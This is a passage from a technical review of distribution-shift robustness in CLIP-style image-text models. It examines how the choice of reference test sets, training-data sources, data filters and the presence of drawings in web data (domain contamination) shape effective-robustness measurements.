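The remaining possible explanation was the training images. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on YFCC with almost no use of language. They first trained it on the images alone, using SimCLR, and then with class labels they had found by searching titles and descriptions. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on YFCC. Both models were well above the ImageNet models' line, with similar effective robustness.

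### Which conclusions depend on the reference

The results on captions, prompts and the contrastive loss should all still hold if the reference changes, because they compare models that learned from the same or nearly the same images. The comparison between the YFCC classifier and CLIP is almost as safe, but the classifier's second stage used only images whose text named an ImageNet class, which may have brought it slightly closer to ImageNet than CLIP was.

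As the reversal showed, whether YFCC gives more robustness than ImageNet depends on the reference. But it is still true, more narrowly, that the training images largely determine where a model lies on a plot against ImageNet accuracy.

### Six web sources

*Quality Not Quantity* trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources:

- 15 million pairs from YFCC
- 15 million from LAION
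- 12 million from CC12M, a collection from unspecified web pages
- 12 million from RedCaps, which draws on 350 Reddit communities
- 15 million from the stock-image site Shutterstock
- 5 million from Wikipedia

With ImageNet as the reference, all six sources gave the same line on ImageNet-V2 but differed on the other test sets. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and RedCaps did best on ObjectNet, while LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R.

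In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found similar differences with a fixed training budget of 128 million samples. Their models trained on RedCaps, YFCC and Shutterstock had similar ImageNet scores (23.7%, 23.2% and 22.9%), but their averages over six shifted test sets differed much more (16.6%, 13.7% and 19.1%). The six test sets were the four used throughout these comparisons plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O.

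ImageNet matches none of these web sources exactly, but some may resemble it more than others. *Quality Not Quantity* derives a formula that shows why this matters, although the paper doesn't use it for this purpose. In a simplified problem with two classes, each dataset has a direction along which the classes separate. Models trained on one source then fall on a line with

slope = [cos(θ_OOD, θ) · ρ_OOD] / [cos(θ_ref, θ) · ρ_ref]

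Here θ is the direction for the training data, and θ_OOD and θ_ref are the directions for the OOD and reference test sets. The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each ρ measures how clearly the classes separate in a test set. Accuracies are on the probit scale.

Suppose two sources each have a cosine of 0.6 with a test set of sketches, but their cosines with ImageNet are 0.9 and 0.7. If ρ is the same for both test sets, the slopes are 0.67 and 0.86. A model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet would then get 63.7% on sketches if trained on the first source and 67.3% if trained on the second. The second source looks more robust only because it is less like ImageNet. With equal amounts of equally clean data, both sources would give the same accuracy on sketches.

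By the same formula, two reference test sets solve the problem if the OOD direction is a weighted sum of the two reference directions. On the probit scale, OOD accuracy is then a weighted sum of the two reference accuracies. The weights are the same for every training source, so all models lie on one plane. If the OOD direction has a part that neither reference shares, a source that supplies this part can still lift a model above the plane.

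### LAION's lead over YFCC

The ranking of LAION and YFCC shows how much the reference can matter. In Shi and colleagues' averages, LAION models had higher single-ID effective robustness than YFCC models, but slightly lower multi-ID effective robustness. This table subtracts the YFCC models' average from the LAION models' average on each test set, in percentage points:

| OOD test set | LAION minus YFCC, single-ID | LAION minus YFCC, multi-ID |
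|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +6.0 | −1.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +6.8 | −2.0 |
| ObjectNet | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Average | +3.4 | −0.8 |

LAION's lead under single-ID evaluation came almost entirely from the two test sets of renditions. Its lead on those sets disappeared when the predictors included accuracy on LAION.

Shi and colleagues compared each source with ImageNet but never with the other, so the 0.8-point difference in the table is little evidence that YFCC is the better source.

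A direct comparison would need a YFCC test set, a LAION test set and models trained on mixtures of the two sources. *Quality Not Quantity* trained models on such mixtures, with 15 million pairs in total and varying shares from each source. As LAION's share grew, the line moved smoothly from YFCC's position to LAION's. With all 30 million pairs, the line still fell between those of the two sources. The paper concludes that mixing dilutes the robustness of the better source. That conclusion also relies on ImageNet as the only reference, so the shift may partly reflect a gradual change in the mixtures' distance from ImageNet.

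### How a filter changes the comparison

Filtering can cause the same problem within a single source. If a filter keeps images that look like ImageNet's, ImageNet accuracy rises, and so does the out-of-distribution accuracy that the baseline predicts. If accuracy on sketches stays the same, effective robustness falls.

In *INFCLIP*, Ki and Chung (2026) trained CLIP models on subsets of CC12M, using the same number of training steps for every subset. One of their filters ranks images by how similar they are to ImageNet's classes, using features from an existing CLIP model. Training on the top half gave 29.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 24.5% for a random half, but accuracy on ImageNet-R was lower, at 27.8% compared with 30.1%.

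Ki and Chung report raw accuracies, but they also trained models on random subsets with 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the data. These five models can serve as a single-ID baseline. On the logit scale, a line through them fits each of the four OOD test sets to within about half a point. For ImageNet-R, the line is

logit(ImageNet-R accuracy) = 0.94 · logit(ImageNet accuracy) + 0.23

The next table compares the image-filtered model with these baselines. The numbers are rounded, and the last column is in percentage points.

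| OOD test set | Random half | Image-filtered half | Predicted for the filtered model | Single-ID effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 20.7% | 25.2% | 24.9% | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 30.1% | 27.8% | 35.5% | −7.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.9% | 12.5% | 17.8% | −5.4 |
| ObjectNet | 14.8% | 14.9% | 17.3% | −2.4 |

On ImageNet-R, 2.3 points of the 7.7-point deficit come from lower accuracy on renditions, and the other 5.4 come from the higher prediction. On ObjectNet, the filtered model is as accurate as the random one, so the whole deficit comes from the prediction. The baselines extend slightly beyond the random models here, none of which scored above 24.5% on ImageNet, but the gaps on renditions are too large for this extrapolation to explain.

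The filter did lower performance on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, probably because it discarded drawings, which look unlike ImageNet's photographs. The losses are many times larger than the variation between training runs, and the same pattern appeared when Ki and Chung used the smaller CC3M collection. For someone who needs a classifier for renditions, the relevant loss is 2.3 points of accuracy, but the single-ID measure makes it look more than three times as large.

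Other filters had different effects. One common method keeps the pairs whose image and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model. On CC12M, keeping the top half raised accuracy by 3.1 points on ImageNet, 5.1 on ImageNet-R and 3.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with the random half. Against the same baselines, the resulting model's effective robustness was +1.5 on ImageNet-R and +0.6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

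Ki and Chung's own score combines caption match, similarity to ImageNet and how distinctive a pair is. It gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet (33.3%) and ImageNet-R (39.6%), but its effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only +0.1, so the gain there was about what one would expect from the gain on ImageNet.

*Quality Not Quantity* gives a theoretical argument that filtering can improve robustness. The better a training example agrees with an existing, more robust model, the more likely the filter is to keep it. In the paper's simplified setting, the filtered data gives a steeper slope than the unfiltered data, though no steeper than the existing model's. But "more robust" here means a slope closer to 1 with one reference test set. By the formula above, the slope can rise because the filtered data is more like the OOD test set or because it is less like the reference.

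### Filters in DataComp

Gadre and colleagues built DataComp as a benchmark for choosing training data. Participants filter a pool of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, and the training code and budget stay fixed. These are some of the results with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs and a budget of 1.28 billion samples:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over six shifted test sets |
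|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| Caption contains an ImageNet class name | 317 million | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| Image resembles ImageNet's images | 293 million | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Best 30% by caption match | 384 million | 57.8% | 47.4% |
| Resembles ImageNet's images and among the best 30% by caption match | 140 million | 63.1% | 50.8% |

The image filter scored 1.1 points higher than the caption filter on ImageNet and 1.1 points lower on the shifted test sets. This fits Shirali and Hardt's account of LAIONet, in which selecting by caption leaves more variety within a class than selecting by image. For example, a drawing of a hen can pass a caption filter but may fail a filter based on similarity to photographs. However, the caption filter also used the full ImageNet collection's list of about 21,000 classes, while the image filter used the usual 1,000.

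Gadre and colleagues plotted the filtered models against ImageNet accuracy and found that they formed a reliable trend above the line for ImageNet models. This suggests that a better filter mostly moves a model along the trend. Filters can still differ by a few points, though. Relative to a straight line between the unfiltered model and the most accurate one in the table, the caption filter is about 1 point above and the image filter about 1 point below. That gap is larger than the difference between LAION and YFCC models in the corrected averages.

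An experiment with Shutterstock images shows the effect of drawings more directly. With 128 million training samples, a model trained only on photographs scored 34.2% on ImageNet and 20.9% on the shifted test sets. A model trained on the full Shutterstock collection, which also includes illustrations and vector graphics, scored 31.3% and 25.4%. With 1.28 billion samples, a model trained only on vector graphics scored 12.6% on ImageNet and 22.3% on the shifted test sets, so it makes little sense to call ImageNet in-distribution for that model.

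Sources and filters also overlap, since LAION is itself a filtered collection of web data. When Gadre and colleagues applied LAION's filtering rule to their own pool and trained a model on 130 million of the resulting pairs, it scored 55.3% on ImageNet, compared with 55.7% for the same number of pairs from LAION-2B. A comparison of LAION with YFCC is therefore partly a comparison of filtering rules.

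### Filters judged by average accuracy

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compares filtered and unfiltered training sets by average accuracy over ImageNet and several of its shifted variants. Filtering DataComp's pool by caption match raised this average from 43% to 53% for a smaller network and from 72% to 75% for a larger one. The filtered data made better classifiers, but we can't tell from these averages whether the models became more robust, because the averages include ImageNet accuracy and the comparison doesn't control for it.

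Some of their other comparisons also vary the filter and the source at the same time. They count LAION as unfiltered, although it has its own filtering rule, and compare it with collections that other teams built from different raw data.

In a separate experiment, Tu and colleagues did control for accuracy. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test images for factors such as pose, background and shape. For each factor, they compared a model's accuracy on the relevant images with its accuracy on all of ImageNet-X. Models trained on LAION were more robust than OpenAI's CLIP models to unusual shapes, but less robust to unusual poses or backgrounds. As in *Quality Not Quantity*, no source was the most robust in every case. The reference images again come from ImageNet, so the result could change if they came from either model's training data instead.

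### Giving each filter its own test set

None of these studies scores filters with a separate ID test set for each filtered dataset. DataComp's data would be well suited to this. Its smaller pools are random subsets of the larger ones, so the 1.28-billion pool contains many pairs from the same distribution that a model trained on the 128-million pool has not seen. Researchers could use images from these pairs to test models trained on the raw pool, and images from the pairs that pass a filter to test models trained on the filtered dataset. They would first have to remove near-copies of training images.

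Labelling the images by caption would cause a problem that didn't arise with YFCC and LAION. Every labelled image would have a class name in its caption, so nearly all those with English captions would pass DataComp's caption filter. The test sets for the raw and filtered data would then be almost the same, so the plane couldn't separate the two. People would instead have to label at least a sample of the images by looking at them.

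The comparison would also need models between the two extremes, which could be trained on the pairs that a filter keeps plus varying shares of the pairs it discards. The two ID accuracies may still rise and fall together because the filtered data is part of the raw pool, and this would leave the slopes uncertain. Filters that change the mix of images a lot, such as the ImageNet-similarity filter, would be easier to study than mild ones.

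The compute required is manageable. DataComp's smallest training run takes about 4 hours on one A100 graphics processor, but most of the resulting models score below the 5% ImageNet accuracy that Shi and colleagues required. A run at the next size up takes ten times as long, roughly 40 hours, so training 100 models would take about 4,000 hours, a tenth of the time for a single run at DataComp's largest size.

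Ensembles might further reduce the amount of training needed. *Quality Not Quantity* found that averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gives accuracies on the same line as those of a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. If this also holds for accuracy on several ID test sets, which the paper didn't test, researchers could replace many of the mixture models with weighted averages of the outputs of models they already have.

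## Whether the correction hides real robustness

Shi and colleagues' conclusion that zero-shot CLIP models gain no effective robustness rests on a short argument:

1. A model's OOD accuracy is predictable from its accuracies on the ID test sets.
2. Effective robustness is the OOD accuracy that remains after subtracting this prediction.
3. For zero-shot CLIP models almost nothing remains, so they have no more effective robustness than ordinary classifiers.

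The first premise is an empirical finding, and it holds well for the models in the fit, even on ImageNet-R. The second premise is a definition, and it makes sense as long as the ID accuracies measure something other than robustness, such as general skill at recognising objects. If an ID accuracy partly measures robustness itself, subtracting the prediction also subtracts the benefit of that robustness.

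### The over-control objection

Statisticians call this mistake over-control. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug prevents strokes, but compare only patients with equal blood pressure. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, they will find no effect, even though it prevents strokes.

Correcting for LAION accuracy could hide some of the real robustness that a model gains from training on LAION. The earlier estimate by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION and 0.4% of ImageNet, counts only images their classifier was nearly certain about. With its default thresholds, the shares are 13.9% and 1.2%. A random 15 million LAION images, like the sample that Shi and colleagues used, would then contain roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million renditions, while ImageNet's training set contains 5,000 to 15,000. A model trained on LAION therefore trains on many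 drawings. The LAION test set comes from the same captioned images, so it should contain drawings too, and a high score on it partly reflects skill at recognizing renditions.

Over-control could happen even if the LAION test set contained only photographs. Models trained on more LAION data do better on LAION's test images relative to ImageNet's, and they have also seen more drawings. In the regression, LAION accuracy can therefore indicate how much LAION data a model has seen. The accuracy predicted from the ID accuracies then includes gains that came from seeing drawings.

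### The reply: a familiar style is not a shift

One can reply that subtracting this benefit is correct, because controlling for ID accuracy is meant to remove the accuracy a model gains from familiar kinds of images. Sketches are a distribution shift for a model trained on photographs, but not for one that has trained on a million drawings.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues use "domain contamination" to mean that the training data contains images in the test set's style, and "sample contamination" to mean that it contains copies of the test images. For example, a training set can contain no copies from a test set of drawings but still contain millions of other drawings.

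Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that it's unclear whether the usual OOD test sets are still OOD for models with large-scale training data. They also assume that the ID test sets are closer to one another than to the OOD test set, which is less plausible for ImageNet-R if a tenth of LAION's images are renditions.

But the reply also weakens their conclusion. If ImageNet-R isn't OOD for LAION models, neither high accuracy on it nor a multi-ID value near zero is good evidence about whether those models are robust. To find out whether a model learns anything from broad data beyond the styles in that data, researchers would have to change the training data.

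### Removing the images most similar to the test sets

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 1,553 ImageNet-Sketch images, about 3% of that test set, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of 18. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled images in LAION. It correctly classified 69% of sketches with near-duplicates there and 35% of those with the least similar counterparts.

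To test whether such images explain CLIP's accuracy, they made LAION as dissimilar to each test set as ImageNet is. They measured the similarity s of two images by the cosine between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a CLIP image encoder produces for them. For each test image t, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set:

s_max(t) = the largest s(t, x) over all ImageNet training images x

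They then deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded s_max(t). For instance, if the closest ImageNet image to a sketch of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6.

They started from a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which has about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images and pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million. They trained a new CLIP model on each version:

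| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 59.7% | 44.0% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 59.5% | 44.1% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| Pruned for six test sets at once | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by only 5.4 points. The line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% for a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet, so the pruned model was still about 30 points above it. The result doesn't depend on exactly where that line lies, because a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet reached only 27.6% on the sketches despite its much higher ImageNet accuracy of 77.2%.

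Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images can't be the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training data is large and diverse. They also pointed out that the experiment had a gap, because pruning removed sketches of dogs that closely resembled a test sketch of a dog but left sketches of other animals and objects.

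In the follow-up study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their rendition classifier on the set pruned for all six test sets and found that at least 6.4% of it, about 12 million images, were still renditions. The share before pruning was 7.9%, so pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. The pruning experiment rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but it gives little evidence of how CLIP would perform without drawings.

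### Training on photographs alone

The follow-up study removed the whole style from the training data. One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION images into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Images with fine-grained texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm, for example, was labelled ambiguous. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

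Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels, then used the classifiers to build two datasets from the deduplicated LAION: LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They set the threshold so that 98% of the images the classifiers accepted in a validation set were classified correctly, and left out the nearly two-thirds of LAION that didn't clearly belong to either group.

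The test sets needed cleaning too. ImageNet-R shrank from 30,000 images to about 15,800 when they kept only clear renditions. The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on equal numbers of images and tested them on cleaned versions of five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions. Some of these came from DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles. The table gives average accuracies:

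| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The random sample also differs from LAION-Natural by including the ambiguous images, so the last two rows are cleaner evidence. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point.

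The loss didn't shrink with more data. Between 4 million and 57 million training images, models trained on LAION-Natural stayed at around 40% of the accuracy of models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, on most of the rendition test sets. On photographs, their accuracy was about the same or higher. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the pattern to continue at larger scales, though they didn't test beyond 57 million images.

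They also plotted the models' accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch against their ImageNet accuracy. The LAION-Natural models were much closer to the line for ImageNet models than those trained on ordinary LAION, so most of the advantage on renditions came from training on renditions. Web photographs still helped a little with drawings, and a model that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on the rendition test sets.

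The classifier sorted images by style but did not balance the objects in them. If LAION's drawings show the objects in the rendition test sets more often than its photographs do, part of the gain would come from training on more examples of those objects. That effect could hardly explain a gap of more than 20 points, given that accuracy on photographs barely changed.

### Where the photograph-only model would fall on the plane

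These results also allow a rough check of the over-control objection. Suppose a LAION test set consisted of 90% photographs and 10% renditions, and the models' accuracies on it matched the averages in the table. The LAION-Natural model would score

0.9 × 39.7% + 0.1 × 17.8% = 37.5%

and the model trained on the random sample would score

0.9 × 37.0% + 0.1 × 39.6% = 37.3%

The two scores are almost equal because the LAION-Natural model's small lead on photographs offsets its large deficit on the few renditions. The two models' accuracies on ordinary test sets of photographs, including ImageNet, were also within a point of each other on average. A plane fitted to ImageNet and LAION accuracy would therefore predict nearly the same accuracy on renditions for both models, although their actual accuracies differ by 22 points.

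If the model trained on the random sample were near the plane, as Shi and colleagues' LAION models were, the LAION-Natural model would be about 20 points below the plane. It would seem extremely fragile on the multi-ID measure, though it looks fairly ordinary next to ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy. Nobody appears to have run this comparison, and DomainNet images are only a rough substitute for LAION's.

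The calculation suggests that the LAION test set contains too few drawings to explain the good fit on ImageNet-R. More likely, LAION accuracy predicts rendition accuracy because, in Shi and colleagues' pool, more LAION data always meant more renditions. The objection is therefore right that the plane subtracts a benefit of LAION's drawings. Strictly, a comparison that included LAION-Natural models would also need a test set of LAION photographs. The difference between a model's scores on all of LAION and on the photographs alone would then measure its skill at renditions, which the baseline could also subtract.

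### Why style overlap can't explain the gap on photographs

On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found by contrast that models trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION, with ImageNet as the reference. If drawings in the training data had caused the lead over ImageNet models on these test sets, removing the drawings should have reduced it.

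Near-copies don't explain it either. ObjectNet had no near-copies in either training set, and ImageNet-V2 had 24 in LAION-400M and 10 in ImageNet. In the pruning experiment, removing the roughly 270,000 LAION images that were too similar to either test set changed accuracy on that test set by less than 0.3 points.

That leaves the mismatch between ImageNet's test set and LAION's training data. Shi and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since adding LAION accuracy to the baseline removed nearly all of their LAION models' lead on both test sets. The correction can't have removed an effect of drawings here, since the lead doesn't depend on them.

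Near-copies account for a small part of the mismatch. In ImageNet's test set, 1,336 images (2.7%) have near-copies in ImageNet's training set, while only 70 have near-copies in LAION-400M. An ImageNet model that would otherwise score 75% could gain at most about 0.7 points by classifying all 1,336 correctly. The rest of the advantage that ImageNet models have on this test set must have other causes, such as the stereotypical images that Shirali and Hardt describe.

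A version of the over-control objection still applies to photographs. LAION's photographs are more varied than ImageNet's, so they may teach a model to recognise objects from odd angles, which is what ObjectNet tests. LAION accuracy would also measure this ability, so controlling for that accuracy would hide a real benefit. On Shirali and Hardt's LAION test set, ImageNet models that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes lost slightly less accuracy than the others, which is weak evidence that broader training data helps.

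However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues report similar effective robustness on photographs for models trained on all their LAION subsets, including LAION-Rendition. A model trained almost entirely on drawings can't owe its position above the ImageNet line to varied photographs. It may have learned about viewpoints from the drawings, but a simpler explanation is that ImageNet accuracy understates the skill of any model that wasn't trained on ImageNet. This favours the mismatch in training data over a real gain in robustness, though it doesn't rule out a small gain on ObjectNet, where the plane fits least well.

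### What CLIP manages on a style left out of training

LAION-Natural removes all renditions at once, so it can't show whether training on some styles helps with another. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which styles and classes a model was trained on. They started with ImageNet-Captions, the set of ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text, and added images from DomainNet. DomainNet contains photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles called "quickdraw" images.

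For each style, they tested the models on 15 classes, such as banana, lion and saxophone, with all 345 class names as possible answers. They compared four main kinds of training data:

- photographs only
- photographs and the other four styles, but nothing in the tested style
- the same, plus images in the tested style of the 330 other classes
- the same again, plus images in the tested style of the 15 tested classes, as an upper bound

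They kept the training sets for a given style at similar sizes, so that a model with more styles didn't simply have more data. These are average accuracies over three training runs:

| Tested style | Photographs only | Tested style left out | Tested style included, except the 15 classes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
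| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |

For sketches and clipart, training on other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between training on photographs alone and the upper bound. The model did generalise to a style it hadn't seen, but the styles are related. Clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, and sketches helped most with clipart. Training on other styles didn't improve results on paintings.

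When CLIP's training data included quickdraw doodles of the 330 other classes, the model recognised about half of the doodles in those classes but only 1.7% of those in the 15 held-out ones. Kempf and colleagues found that the network's intermediate layers processed doodles differently from the other styles, so what it had learned about lions in photographs or paintings didn't carry over to doodles of lions. Removing all mention of style from the captions brought the final embeddings closer together, but accuracy on the held-out classes stayed below 1%.

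Oddly, training on sketches of 330 classes gave slightly lower accuracy than training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of those 330 classes. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy on the held-out classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The new accuracy is about 70% of the way from the photograph-only model to the upper bound.

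This could explain the pruning result. The pruned LAION still had millions of drawings, many presumably of other objects, along with plenty of photographs of the tested classes. CLIP may have combined the two, recognising a sketch of a dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Kempf and colleagues suggest this but say ruling out other factors would take further analysis. Pruning also removed a sketch of a dog only if it was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, so some of the accuracy could have come from training on the remaining sketches of the tested classes.

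Kempf and colleagues' models were small by current standards, with base datasets of about 0.5 million to 10 million images. The larger base datasets also brought the contamination back. With CC12M as the base, the "photographs only" model scored 48.3% on sketches, compared with 19.6% for ImageNet-Captions. CC12M itself contains many sketches and clipart, so leaving out DomainNet's sketches no longer removed that style from the training data.

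### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so other researchers have looked for domain contamination in existing models. Their results support the same conclusion as the retraining experiments, but each study has a problem that retraining avoids.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a LAION-trained CLIP model on some image styles and tested it on others. They split the test images by how closely the model's embedding of each image matched that of its correct label before fine-tuning. The method with the best overall average scored 84.7% on the well-matched images, which they call "in-pretraining", and 57.1% on the rest.

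The second group may still be in LAION, however, and its images are also harder, partly because their objects tend to take up less of the picture. Even a model fine-tuned on the tested style dropped from 91.0% to 75.8%, so over half of the 27.6-point gap would probably remain without any change of style. Teterwak and colleagues also found that having a similar image in LAION predicted accuracy only weakly, and that how well the model had learned to connect an image with its label mattered more.

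In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained its image encoder until a classifier could no longer separate DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on about 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The resulting model's accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had only the ordinary training. Its accuracy on DomainNet's photographs was also lower, at 73.3% compared with 80.7%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was lower by less than a point. The procedure seems to have damaged CLIP's ability to recognize DomainNet images more than its ability to recognize sketches in general, so the resulting model is a poor substitute for one that has never seen a drawing.

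Son and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Performance was worse on datasets less like ImageNet, with a correlation of −0.76 between performance and a score that combined the unfamiliarity of the images with that of the class names. Image unfamiliarity alone had a correlation of only −0.10, compared with −0.61 for class names, so this result is mainly evidence about new classes rather than new styles.

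### How much of the dispute is about the word

Fang and colleagues concluded that training data determines CLIP's robustness, while Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no robustness gain. But they largely agree about the accuracies. Both found that web-trained models do better on shifted test sets than ImageNet models with equal ImageNet accuracy, and attributed the difference to the training data.

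Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the advantage robustness. Taori and colleagues, who introduced effective robustness, found that most techniques provide no robustness to natural shifts. They described training on larger and more diverse datasets as the main exception, so they counted an advantage from broader data as robustness. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, such an advantage counts only if it exceeds what a model's accuracy on each source of training data predicts.

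There is also the factual question of whether broad web data helps with kinds of images it doesn't contain. Neither study could test this for drawings, because the web-trained models in both had trained on drawings. The later experiments suggest that web photographs alone help only a little, and that training on several styles helps with a related style but not with one as different as doodles. For shifts between photographs, it's still unclear whether any real gain remains once the mismatch with ImageNet is removed.

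For choosing a model, the older reading, which compares models at equal ImageNet accuracy, is mostly the better guide. A museum sorting drawings benefits from the drawings in LAION whether or not that benefit is called robustness. At equal ImageNet accuracy, Shi and colleagues' LAION models scored about 19 points higher on ImageNet-R than the ImageNet models. The museum would lose this advantage if it treated the two groups as equivalent because their multi-ID values are nearly the same. The advantage depends on the web containing similar images. For unusual material, such as scans from an old instrument, it would be safer to label a few hundred examples and compare the models' accuracies directly.

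Shi and colleagues' reading is the better starting point for studying generalization, because it doesn't count recognising a style from the training data as robustness. It still isn't enough for renditions, because a multi-ID value near zero on ImageNet-R doesn't show how a LAION model would perform on drawings if its training data had contained none. Training the model only on photographs tests this directly.

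## Other ways to compare models trained on different data

Training CLIP on photographs alone takes a lot of compute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used roughly 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to train about 28 CLIP models. The multi-ID measure needs around a hundred models, although they can be smaller.

Some approaches take less compute because they use existing models. One keeps ImageNet as the only reference but measures how bad a model's mistakes are instead of how many it makes. Another replaces the OOD test sets with images that should be difficult for web-trained models too.

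### Measuring how bad the mistakes are

*LCA-on-the-Line* scores mistakes with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so each class has a place in the tree. For any two classes, the lowest common ancestor (LCA) is the narrowest category that contains both. If a model predicts class y′ for an image of class y, and N is their lowest common ancestor, the LCA distance is

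D(y′, y) = I(y) − I(N), with I(node) = −log₂(share of all classes under that node)

If every class sits at the end of a branch, this simplifies to log₂(n), where n is the number of classes under N. A mistake therefore counts as worse when the narrowest category containing both classes is broader.

Take an invented tree with eight classes: cat, lion, dog, wolf, car, truck, chair and table.

| Mistake | Lowest common ancestor | Classes under it | Distance |
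|---|---|---|---|
| Cat called a lion | Feline | 2 | 1 |
| Cat called a dog | Animal | 4 | 2 |
| Cat called a car | Everything | 8 | 3 |

A model's score is its average distance over the images it gets wrong, and lower is better. A model that mislabels 40 of 100 cat images as dogs scores 2, while one that mislabels 10 of 100 as cars scores 3, so the less accurate model gets the better score.

### Results for 75 models

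Shi, Gare and colleagues tested 36 vision models, which learned from ImageNet's class labels, and 39 vision-language models, which learned from images with text. Most of the vision-language models were versions of CLIP. For each OOD test set, this table shows how well a straight line predicts accuracy (R²) from either ImageNet accuracy or LCA distance on ImageNet:

| OOD test set | All models, accuracy | All models, LCA | Vision models, accuracy | Vision models, LCA | Vision-language models, accuracy | Vision-language models, LCA |
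|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.996 | 0.956 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 | 0.824 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 | 0.523 | 0.549 | 0.578 | 0.691 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.945 | 0.936 |

Across all 75 models, LCA distance predicts performance much better than ImageNet accuracy does on every test set except ImageNet-V2. Within each family, vision models or vision-language models, the two measures predict about equally well, except that LCA distance has a modest advantage among vision-language models on ImageNet-A. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the difference between the families. Vision-language models have lower LCA distances than vision models with similar ImageNet accuracy, and they also do better on most of the shifted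 images.

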